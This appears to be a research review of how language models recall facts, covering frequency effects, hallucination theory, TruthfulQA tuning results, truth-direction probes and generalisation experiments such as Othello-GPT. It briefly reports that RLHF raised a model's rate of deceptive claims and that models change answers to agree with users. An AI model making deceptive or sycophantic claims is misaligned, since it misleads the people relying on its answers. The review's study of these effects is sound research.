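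The best accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in a year, but the scores may not be strictly comparable because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists version 1.1 of the test. Model size may have contributed to the rise. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 led at launch because of its size, which Elon Musk had said was 3 trillion parameters.

None of this tests the frequency explanation directly, because outsiders do not know how often these models' corpora state the answers. The closed-book questions by Cheng and colleagues are a little more informative. Wikipedia supports every answer, so the answers were very probably in the models' training data, yet Gemini 3 Pro missed almost a quarter of them. A fact's presence in the corpus is therefore not enough for a model to recall it.

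### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

There is also a mathematical theory of rare facts, which starts with the probability that the next fact someone writes down is not in the corpus. Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate this probability, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a corpus contains ten statements of birth dates: four about Albert Einstein, four about Marie Curie, one about the harbour master and one about a village schoolteacher. Two of the ten statements are about somebody who appears only once, so the Good-Turing estimate is a 20% chance that the next such statement will be about somebody new.

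This works because a statement removed at random from the ten can stand in for the next one that somebody will write. There is a 20% chance that the removed statement is about the harbour master or the schoolteacher, and in that case none of the other nine mentions the same person.

Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate. If a corpus had 100 million such statements, and 20 million were about people who appear only once, the estimate would be 20%. According to a formula quoted by Kalai and colleagues, that estimate would have a 99% probability of being within 0.06 percentage points of the truth. This assumes that the statements are drawn independently from the same source, which is not true of web pages that copy one another.

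Half of the people in the tiny corpus appear only once, but they account for only 20% of the statements. The gap is much wider on the Zipf curve used earlier for the whole corpus, where about half of all distinct facts appear once but make up only about 2% of factual statements. Facts that appear once presumably make up a much larger share of statements about ordinary people's birth dates, since few others write about them.

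### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala connect this estimate to the errors of language models. They consider a model that has finished its main training and generates text freely. They assume that every document in its corpus is true and contains at most one fact, that the facts are arbitrary, and that the model is *calibrated*, meaning its probabilities match how often things occur in real text. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

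About 20% of future statements will concern people whom the large corpus of birth dates does not mention. A model that only repeated dates from the corpus would be miscalibrated, because it would give statements from the corpus 100% of the probability although they make up only 80% of real text. A calibrated model must therefore put about 20% of its probability on statements that are not in the corpus. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so almost all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

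Their simplest theorem makes this exact. With at least 99% probability,

share of false statements ≥ m − c − 300 × T/F − 7/√n,

where m is the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, c measures how badly calibrated the model is, T and F are the numbers of possible true and false statements, and n is the number of documents. *Innovation* (2026), which extends this theory, summarises the result for calibrated models: they must state falsehoods at a rate roughly equal to the probability of the facts that the corpus leaves out.

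The multiplier of 300 limits where the theorem is useful. A birthday given as a day and a month has 364 false alternatives, and 300/364 is about 0.82. The guaranteed minimum share of false statements is then 0.20 − 0.82, which is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It works better for facts with a huge number of false alternatives, such as who ate which sandwich where and on which day.

Kalai and colleagues derive a much tighter bound, which also covers models that answer questions. They imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. If there are E possible errors, the test accepts a statement as true when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. They prove that

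error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements the test gets wrong) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and δ is another measure of poor calibration.

The proof covers the test's two kinds of mistake. The test accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a probability of more than 1/E, so each such mistake adds at least 1/E to the model's error rate. The test rejects a true statement when the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model gives rejected statements the same total probability as they have in real text. Rejected true statements can account for at most V/E of this probability, so rejected false statements must account for the rest.

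Suppose the model has never read a person's birthday and gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the test's threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects every date, including the correct one. The true statement makes up half the test, so the test is wrong half the time. Doubling this gives an error rate close to 100%, and the model will in fact be wrong in 364 cases out of 365.

For arbitrary facts, with N training examples, they conclude that with 99% probability

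error rate ≥ m − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates per person and m = 20%, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18.0% of the time. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that would be wrong at most 20.1% of the time. The 20% estimate is therefore nearly exact in this idealised case, provided people ask about birthdays as often as the corpus mentions them. If they ask more about obscure people, models will make more errors.

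Calibration is a realistic assumption for a model that has just finished its main training. If the model gave the more probable statements too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce its training loss, so training tends to correct the mismatch.

In the theory, an ideal learner remembers every fact it has read, even once, and makes errors only on facts it has never read. The theorem therefore does not imply that a model gets facts wrong because they appear only once. Real models also forget or fail to learn much of what they read, so the theory cannot explain why BLOOM was more accurate on facts with 10,000 relevant documents than on facts with ten. That difference depends on how many bits the parameters can hold and how many repetitions a model needs to learn a fact.

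Kalai and Vempala point out that even an uncited paper usually appears on several web pages, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Models still do, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a reference error rate of 38.6% on research questions without web search and 7% with it.

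### Declining to answer

A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers only what it can with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and declines every other question. It never states a falsehood, but it is not calibrated to ordinary text, where people seldom write that they do not know somebody's birthday. Developers can make a model more likely to say "I don't know" after its main training.

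Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage models from answering "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for that answer, so a model always gains by guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 50%.

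A model can make fewer errors by declining more questions, without knowing more facts. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1 but had a higher index because it declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The share of correct answers is therefore more informative than the error rate for studying where correct answers come from.

The theorems also apply only to arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala therefore exclude people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day. A model could learn such a habit and correctly state what the person ate on a day no document describes.

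### Frequent facts have more related evidence

A model can beat guessing on arbitrary facts only by memorising them. So if its accuracy on these facts rises with the number of documents that mention them, repetition must be helping it retain them.

For most benchmark questions, it is hard to tell whether a model remembered the answer or inferred it. Suppose a model is asked whether a famous painter was Dutch. Many documents state his nationality, but many others mention that he was born in Haarlem, studied in Amsterdam and wrote his letters in Dutch. A model that had never stored his nationality could infer it from these details. An obscure painter might appear on only one page, with none of these clues. Accuracy would then rise with frequency whether the model remembered nationalities or inferred them.

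Document counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a fact stated in many documents tends to be hinted at in many others. Kandpal and colleagues counted and deleted both kinds of document. Smith and colleagues counted whole topics, so their measure of frequency includes even more related material.

A more precise experiment would delete only the documents that state the answer, keep everything else about the subject, and compare arbitrary and derivable facts that had appeared equally often. Accuracy on birth dates should then fall to the level of guessing. If the model can infer nationality, its accuracy on the nationalities of the painter and others like him should fall much less.

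## When documents disagree, does the model repeat the more frequent answer?

Another way to test the frequency explanation is to ask questions on which documents contradict one another. If 70 documents give one answer and 30 give another, then under this explanation a model should favour the more common answer, whether or not it is true. If the model always picks the most probable answer, it should give the common one every time.

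A model that repeats the most frequent answer can still be right when fewer than half of the documents are. If 40 documents give a painter's correct birth year, and another 60 give 20 different wrong years with three documents for each, the correct year is still the most common by far. Slips of memory and typing errors tend to be scattered like this. If the frequency explanation is right, models should get facts wrong mainly where many people make the same mistake.

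### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The paper defines an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that has a high probability in the training text. Other false answers come from a failure to learn. For example, GPT-3 gave 1241 × 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643, and presumably no document had taught it that answer. Larger models match their training text more closely, so they should make fewer multiplication errors but repeat more misconceptions.

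The results were consistent with this. The smallest version of GPT-3 completed the mirror question with "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The largest model in another family, GPT-Neo/J, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoiding falsehoods on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. But uninformative answers such as "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

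The low scores partly reflect how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They tested their early questions on GPT-3, dropped the ones it consistently got right, and used what they learned to write 380 more. The effect of size is harder to dismiss, because larger models did better on questions with the same syntax that did not involve misconceptions. But nobody counted how many documents gave each answer. "Seven years of bad luck" is plausibly the most common continuation of a sentence about smashing a mirror, but it is less obvious that most documents about vaccines or the law repeat the popular error.

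### What tuning after the main training changes

Newer models usually do better on TruthfulQA, and much of the improvement comes after the main training, when developers tune a model to answer questions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports the accuracy of several open models on a multiple-choice version of the test before and after tuning. The table compares these scores with the same models' scores on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

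| Model | TruthfulQA before tuning | TruthfulQA after tuning | MMLU before tuning | MMLU after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 38% | 45% | 56% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1 | 41% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Mistral | 39% | 54% | 58% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 62% | 68% | 71% | 71% |

Tuning raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points and MMLU accuracy by no more than 3. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also shows little change in general knowledge, with the model averaging 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before tuning and 74.0% after. Tuning therefore seems to add few facts and mainly to change which answer a model gives when it has learned more than one from the corpus.

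Some of the gain may come from the models handling the question format better, since OLMo-2 also improved by 8 points on a set of school science questions, slightly more than on TruthfulQA. The main training matters too, since Qwen2.5 scored higher before tuning than the other three did after it. Its developers may have chosen better text, or its training corpus may have contained the test, which has been public since 2021. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that TruthfulQA questions have leaked into training data.

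Larger tuned models score in the same range. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists 57.7% for DeepSeek-V2 Chat, 62.9% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 67.0% for Qwen2-72B. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because several versions of the test exist. *DISCO* (2025) describes a revised set of 791 questions, published by the test's creators, in which a model chooses between one correct and one incorrect answer. The closed-book tests that developers now use to compare leading models consist mostly of questions about obscure facts, so a high score on them does not show that a model has stopped repeating popular errors.

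Tuning can also make a model less truthful. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, mostly when developers trained the model to imitate sample answers. In *GRATH* (2024), training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised accuracy by 6.65%, while imitation and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which rewards answers that people rate highly) tended to lower it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised a small Llama model's rate of deceptive claims from 20.9% to 84.5% when the model had no information about the truth. These mixed results are unsurprising if a model has learned both the true and the popular answer, since tuning can then push it towards whichever one is rewarded.

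### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

Real corpora make it hard to isolate the effect of frequency, because true and false claims also differ in style, topic and source. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoided this by writing a program to generate a corpus of 5,000 mathematical problems with step-by-step solutions, covering arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. He then trained small transformers from scratch on each version.

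The usual test of such a model compares the probabilities of the correct solution and one wrong solution, and counts how often the correct one is more probable. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are correct, but has not memorised which of ten possible errors the corpus contains for this problem. It puts 50% on the correct solution and 5% on each error. The correct solution is then ten times as probable as the wrong one in every comparison, even though the model gives correct and wrong solutions the same total probability.

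Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with every error that his program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + … + P(error N)].

In the example, the share is 50/(50 + 10 × 5), or 50%. Any model that only copies frequencies gets 50%, however many forms the error can take. Problems in the main experiment had 12 possible errors on average.

| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the actual error only | Random errors: pairwise wins | One false rule: share |
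|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When correct solutions competed with random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct ones 59.0% of the probability, nine points more than if it had copied frequencies. The excess is 27.6 points if correct solutions are compared only with the error that appears in the corpus, and 37.4 points if pairwise wins are counted. These last two measures are the usual tests, and they overstate the preference for correct solutions three- to fourfold. A model of the same size trained on a second corpus, made by a different program, gave correct solutions 59.4%.

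The low shares of the smallest models do not show a preference for errors. Even when Krestnikov trained a model with 3.5 million parameters on a related corpus with no false rule, it put about a third of its probability on errors it had never seen. Putting probability on such errors could also hide a small preference for correct solutions. On the second corpus, where problems repeated more often, this preference was already visible at 12 million parameters.

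When the false solutions all followed one consistent rule, the correct solutions had no advantage at any size. Their share was slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

When Krestnikov made the false rule more common, the models followed it. When 60% of the solutions were false, they gave the false solution more probability in 72% of pairs. When 80% were false, they did so in 90%. A single rule allows only one error per problem, so scattered errors cannot inflate these figures. He also changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs, and trained models on equal amounts of real and altered text. As the frequency explanation predicts, these models did not favour the real geography, preferring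 the real version of a new paragraph in only 46% to 49% of cases.

### Why scattered errors lose

In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that models favour correct solutions because one rule can generate them all, which makes them easier to compress than a list of unrelated errors. He has since withdrawn his evidence for this. One experiment replaced a single false rule with two, one of which was picked at random for each problem. Pairwise wins for the correct solution rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability stayed at 48%, because the models had divided the probability of an error between two strings.

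His other experiment used one false rule with a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. Larger tables made the rule harder to describe, so if models preferred whatever compresses best, the correct share should have risen with the size of the table. At 86 million parameters, it rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the actual error alone, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against every error the rule could have produced.

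How predictable the errors are seems to matter more than how long the rule is. Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and varied how the error for each problem was chosen. When it was chosen at random, the correct share was between 54% and 57%. When one digit of the problem determined the error, so that a model could learn to predict it, the share fell to between 43% and 45%. The models still gave the correct solution more probability than that error, and the fall could reflect lower confidence in the correct solution rather than a shift towards the false ones.

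However, models evidently don't treat every consistent falsehood as equal to the truth. When the table had only one constant, the false rule was as consistent as any other, yet the correct solution still held 55.6%. That rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the derivation correct, but Krestnikov has no explanation for why this should matter.

This single-author preprint studies small models and makes no claims about commercial ones. Nearly all of its evidence comes from generated mathematics, and on the main corpus the preference for correct answers appeared at only one of four model sizes. It still usefully shows that a model can favour correct answers even when each appears no more often than a wrong one. Each correct solution appeared once, as did the error paired with it, but correct solutions to different problems followed the same rules, while random errors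 did not.

### Inferring what kind of author is writing

Many facts do not follow rules, so a model needs some other basis for choosing between conflicting documents. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that it learns to recognise truthful types of author. A news agency, a medical journal and an encyclopedia cover different subjects, but they share a formal style and agree on many facts. Recognising this type of author, which they call a truthful *persona*, helps a model predict the rest of a document.

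Suppose 80 casual web pages claim that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, and 20 encyclopedic pages deny it. A model that only counted claims would put 80% of its probability on the superstition. A model trained on the same pages could also learn which type of author gives each answer. If the prompt then makes it 90% confident that the author is encyclopedic, it will put only 10% on the superstition.

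If this is right, tuning a model to give true answers on some subjects should make it more truthful on others. Joshi and colleagues tuned Alpaca, an open instruction-following model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. According to an automatic judge, truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. When the researchers marked the answers themselves, the share rose from 32% to 58%. Tuning on false answers lowered the automatic score to 10%. The facts themselves could hardly have transferred, since learning that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help answer whether a cold day disproves global warming.

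Practice at answering questions does not explain the improvement. When Joshi and colleagues tuned the model on the same number of ordinary trivia questions instead, truthfulness fell to 24%, and with search-engine questions it stayed about the same, at 38%. Tuning on a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions worked as well as tuning on four fifths, which suggests that the model was switching to a way of answering it had already learned.

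The model may simply have learned to say "no". Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, so denying the assumption is often correct. They withheld some categories of question from the tuning and still saw improvement on them, but those questions may also assume something false. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, tuning on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that a general habit of answering falsely transfers to other tests is therefore stronger than the evidence that a habit of answering truthfully does.

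They also trained small transformers on artificial arithmetic, where they could control which authors resembled one another. Each operator had two meanings, one of which they randomly labelled "true". For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 if it meant addition and 1 if subtraction. In one corpus, two authors used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, while two others used it at most 20% of the time. In another corpus, each author was truthful about different operators, so there was no group of generally truthful authors.

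Only models trained on the corpus with truthful and untruthful groups reliably extended an author's habits to operators that they had not seen that author use. The models learned which authors agreed with one another, but the researchers chose which meaning of an operator to call "true", and nothing about arithmetic required that choice.

### A truth direction in a one-layer network

A network represents each token it reads as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers have found that true and false statements tend to fall on different sides of a flat boundary in this space. The direction across the boundary is called a *truth direction*, and a simple classifier that looks for one is called a *probe*.

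Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that such a direction can arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat, so a model can predict the rest of the page better if it represents the first claim as false. Unlike the persona hypothesis, this explanation does not require truthful authors to have a recognisable style.

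Their evidence from real text is weak. They used 2,913 news articles with labels for whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "certainly false", and two events from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance predicts. But the label marks events that the article itself presents as not having happened, such as a cancelled meeting, so an entirely accurate article can contain several of them.

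For their main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues built a corpus in which the pattern held by design. Each text had four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. A true text might be "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In a false text, the program replaced both attributes with random ones, as in "France, Rome, Japan, Lima". To predict the last token, it helps to know whether the first pair was true. If a share ρ of the texts is true and there are very many possible attributes, this knowledge saves

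H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits per text. That is one bit when half of the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

In a simplified network with a single layer, the calculation works like this:

1. When the network reads "France", it adds its stored answer, "Paris", to a running vector and subtracts "France".
2. When it reads the attribute "Paris", it does the reverse, adding the matching subject, "France", and subtracting "Paris".
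3. These contributions cancel. If the text says "Rome" instead, the network adds "Italy" and subtracts "Rome", so nothing cancels and all four terms remain.
4. When the network reaches "Japan", it adds its stored answer, "Tokyo". A normalisation step then rescales the whole vector to a fixed length. After a true pair, "Tokyo" makes up much of the vector and the network predicts it confidently. After a false pair, the leftover terms take up part of the length, so the signal for "Tokyo" is weaker.

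If the network adds and subtracts each term with a weight of 1, the squared length of the leftovers is 0 after a true pair and 4 after a false one. The network's normalisation step turns that difference in length into a flat boundary between true and false. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no such boundary exists without normalisation.

The truth direction appeared only after the network had memorised the facts. When all the parameters were trainable and 99% of the texts were true, the network learned the 512 subject–attribute pairs within about 1,000 training steps. At that stage it predicted "Tokyo" almost as confidently after "France, Rome" as after "France, Paris". The truth direction appeared abruptly at about 7,500 steps, and the network then began to give "Tokyo" a lower probability after a false pair. Small transformers trained on real sentences about people and places went through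 the same two phases.

The network therefore uses its truth direction to determine when not to give the true answer. Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, shows some sign of this. It gave the correct ending of a sentence about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Shifting its internal activations along the truth direction tended to raise that probability.

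"True" in these experiments means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training data. If most documents in a corpus gave Lyon as the capital of France, this mechanism would treat "France, Lyon" as true and "France, Paris" as false. A truth direction of this kind can signal that the current document disagrees with the majority, but it cannot correct an error that most documents share.

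### How general truth directions are

To improve accuracy across subjects, a truth direction has to apply to many kinds of statement and influence what the model says. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on statements whose truth depended on definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one type generally worked on the others. These probes mostly failed to detect when the model changed an answer to agree with the user, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on all the types worked on all of them, so the model had both general and specialised truth directions.

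The general direction did not make answers more accurate. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of a smaller Llama model while it chose between correct and incorrect answers to 1,024 factual questions. Specialised directions improved the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, and the general direction reduced them by about 7%. Shifts along any direction had almost no effect when the model initially preferred the wrong answer. So a model may represent truth in general, but this representation does not seem to make its factual answers correct.

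Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, are more sceptical of ordinary probes. They tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Ordinary probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false, and transferred poorly from one subject to another. A probe with a third category, "neither", made this mistake less often and transferred better. Using this probe, they also found that the directions for true and false were not exact opposites.

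The two studies do not fully agree because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a harder test, which included negated sentences and invented names. Their third category makes sense if models compare statements with what they have memorised, since a model has memorised nothing about an invented name such as Staakess. In both studies, however, the true factual statements were almost certainly also the ones that appear more often in documents. A probe that detected agreement with the corpus would therefore have passed most of these tests without detecting truth. Distinguishing truth from agreement with the corpus requires questions where the more frequent answer is false.

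### Familiar associations against the prompt

A common association can lead a model to the wrong answer even when it has learned the relevant fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. In one illustration, a model must match a description to either Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. Most of the description fits both, except for the detail that the physicist did *not* formulate special relativity. A model that relies on the strong association between relativity and Einstein will wrongly choose Einstein.

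With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 23.9% of the questions wrong, GPT-5.2 got 11.8% wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 2.5% wrong. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning got 37.2% wrong. More reasoning reduced Claude's rate to 6.2% and DeepSeek's to 10.6%, but hardly helped GPT-5.2 and did not help Gemini. (Gemini had also helped to write the questions, so its low error rate may be misleading.)

Missing knowledge explains only some of these errors. Hu and colleagues asked separately about the decisive fact for each scientist. Claude had answered both questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist with little reasoning. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model got more than 3.4% wrong.

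Models made similar mistakes on everyday problems. Many advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to get there too. On 500 such questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to the frequency of associations in the corpus, but they could not measure that frequency because the corpora are secret. They show mathematically that a model favours the more frequent association if the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates. This result depends heavily on that condition, which would not hold for a model that used the prompt properly.

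The simplest version of the frequency explanation, that models favour the more famous name, also fails here. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, judging by Wikipedia page views, page length and links, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. With more reasoning, for example, GPT-5.2 got 8.2% of them wrong and 13.5% of the others. The researchers suggest that the misleading association is between a particular scientist and a particular award, job or discovery, and that fame is a poor measure of it.

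Stored associations can also keep a model from repeating a false claim in its prompt. For example, models told that London is the capital of Poland still answered "Warsaw". The same resistance would produce a wrong answer if the prompt were right and the stored association wrong.

### Counting sources instead of claims

The tuning experiment by Joshi and colleagues is the best evidence that a model can be more truthful than it would be if it just repeated the most frequent claim. The model became more truthful about subjects that the tuning did not mention, so its answers cannot depend only on how many documents in the corpus support each one. Krestnikov also found that models favour correct answers over scattered errors more than frequency alone would predict, though the effect was smaller and he found it only in artificial problems. In both cases, the training text already contained the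 correct answers, or the rules that produce them, and the model became better at choosing between answers.

That choice still depends on corpus statistics, but on patterns across many claims rather than the frequency of a single one. A model can recognise a truthful type of author only if the corpus contains many such authors who agree with one another. The one-layer network depends on true statements appearing together, and it treats each subject's most frequent attribute as the true one.

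Neither counting claims nor weighing the quality of sources helps when reliable sources share an error. Suppose every encyclopedia has copied the same wrong birth year for a painter, and only one letter in an archive gives the right one. A historian might reject the wrong year after noticing that it would make the painter six when he joined his guild. To do the same, a model would have to work out the conflict from other facts, however many documents repeat the error.

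## Do models get right facts that no training document states?

The historian who rejects the painter's copied birth year has worked out something that no source states. Researchers can test whether language models can do this by asking them about facts that no training document states. These tests provide the measurement that the argument from size lacks. Models pass some of these tests and fail others that look easier.

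### How to make sure that the answer is missing

The most reliable way to test this is to invent the facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) made up the composer Uriah Hawthorne for *The Reversal Curse*, so a model can learn about him only from the sentences they trained it on. Researchers usually teach invented facts to a finished model through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, because training a large model from scratch costs too much. The weakness of this method is that a model may handle facts learned in fine-tuning differently from those learned during its main training.

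Researchers can also train a model from scratch and withhold some of the data. This works well with small models and artificial data. In ordinary text it is hard to withhold a fact completely, because other documents may state or imply it.

Showing that a training corpus states a fact is much easier than showing that it doesn't. Researchers can search a public corpus, but a search for particular words may miss a statement of the fact. For example, a harbour master's birth date might appear only in a report that he "turned forty on 3 May 2001". A search for "born on 3 May 1961" would miss this, and so would a search for his name together with 1961, because the report doesn't include that year. Broader searches, like the one by Kandpal and colleagues, also pick up documents that don't state the fact.

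Finding a statement of a fact in text may not explain why a model gets that fact right. For *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) searched Google for two ways of stating the same fact. They got 54,800 hits for "jakarta is the capital of indonesia" and 1,290 for "indonesia's capital is jakarta". A model that completes both sentences may have inferred one from the other, or it may have been trained on both. They concluded that they could not distinguish these possibilities using ordinary text, and used artificial data for their main experiments.

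### Games that a network had never seen

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. They represented each of the 60 playable squares as an arbitrary token and gave the network no information about the board, the colours or the rules.

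The model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, the move it gave the highest probability was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version that learned from about 112,000 championship games chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

To check whether the network had stored whole games, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The new network chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time, although it had never seen any of the test games.

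Some of the test *positions* may have appeared in the network's training data, as the researchers acknowledge, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The four opening moves are also mirror images of one another, so every game the researchers removed has a mirror image among the games they left available for training. To benefit from either fact, a system would have to recognise that two different lists of moves lead to the same board or to mirrored boards, which requires much more than storing the lists.

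Othello-GPT also seems to keep track of the board. A probe predicted from the network's internal activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. When Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe classified one disc as the other colour, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since applied new probing methods to several other language models.

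Memorising games cannot explain these results, but the conditions were unusually good for learning rules. All 20 million games followed the same few rules. Facts about people and places seldom follow such strict rules, and few of them come with so many examples.

### Which rules carry over to new facts

Kassner and colleagues tested rules that are closer to everyday facts. They trained BERT, a language model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides, from scratch on short statements made of arbitrary symbols. Each training corpus illustrated one rule and contained the premises (the equivalent of "Barack married Michelle") and 90% of the conclusions that followed from them ("Michelle married Barack"). They then tested BERT on the other 10%. To complete these correctly, it had to recall the premise from training and apply the rule.

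| Rule | Illustration | Correct on unseen conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle, so Michelle married Barack | 98% |
| Equivalence | Birds can fly, so birds are able to fly | 98% |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87% |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal, so a dog has hair | 81% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 21% |
| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep, and sheep than snails, so leopards are faster than snails | 0.01% |

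The high scores are less impressive than they look. Half of the relations in the symmetry corpus were not symmetric and had random facts, but BERT reversed those facts too, in close to 100% of cases. Kassner and colleagues thought this test was partly unfair, because nothing in the corpus showed that any relation was not symmetric. They added relations with evidence that they were not symmetric, but BERT still treated them as symmetric in 85% of new cases. When they added similar evidence to the inversion corpus, the inversion score fell from 87% to 17%.

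BERT had therefore gone beyond its training text, but often by learning a rule that was too broad. Applied to real facts, the rule "if A has a relation to B, then B has the same relation to A" would give the right answer for marriages and the wrong one for parents, so a test made up only of marriages would not reveal the error.

The low scores also depended on the set-up. Negation was hard because the corpus had 1,000 attributes, each with its own opposite. With 125 attributes, BERT scored 91%, but it still did not seem to understand negation in general. When a word had no opposite, BERT often used it to complete both a statement and its denial. Composition became learnable when the researchers sorted the subjects into groups of ten whose members all had the same relations to other groups. Accuracy then rose above 50% and peaked at 76%. Real facts often have this kind of structure. Someone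 who knows that planes are faster than cars and cars are faster than bicycles does not need to learn this separately for each model of plane.

Regularities also make facts easier to memorise. In another experiment, a much smaller version of BERT saw each fact once. It learned all the facts that fitted a group's general pattern, such as one more bird that can fly, but only about 80% of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times, the model learned them all, but its accuracy on the ordinary facts fell to about 90%. When trained on random facts, it learned almost none that appeared fewer than 15 times. So a model may need to see a fact only a few times, or perhaps not at all, if its training data contains many similar facts.

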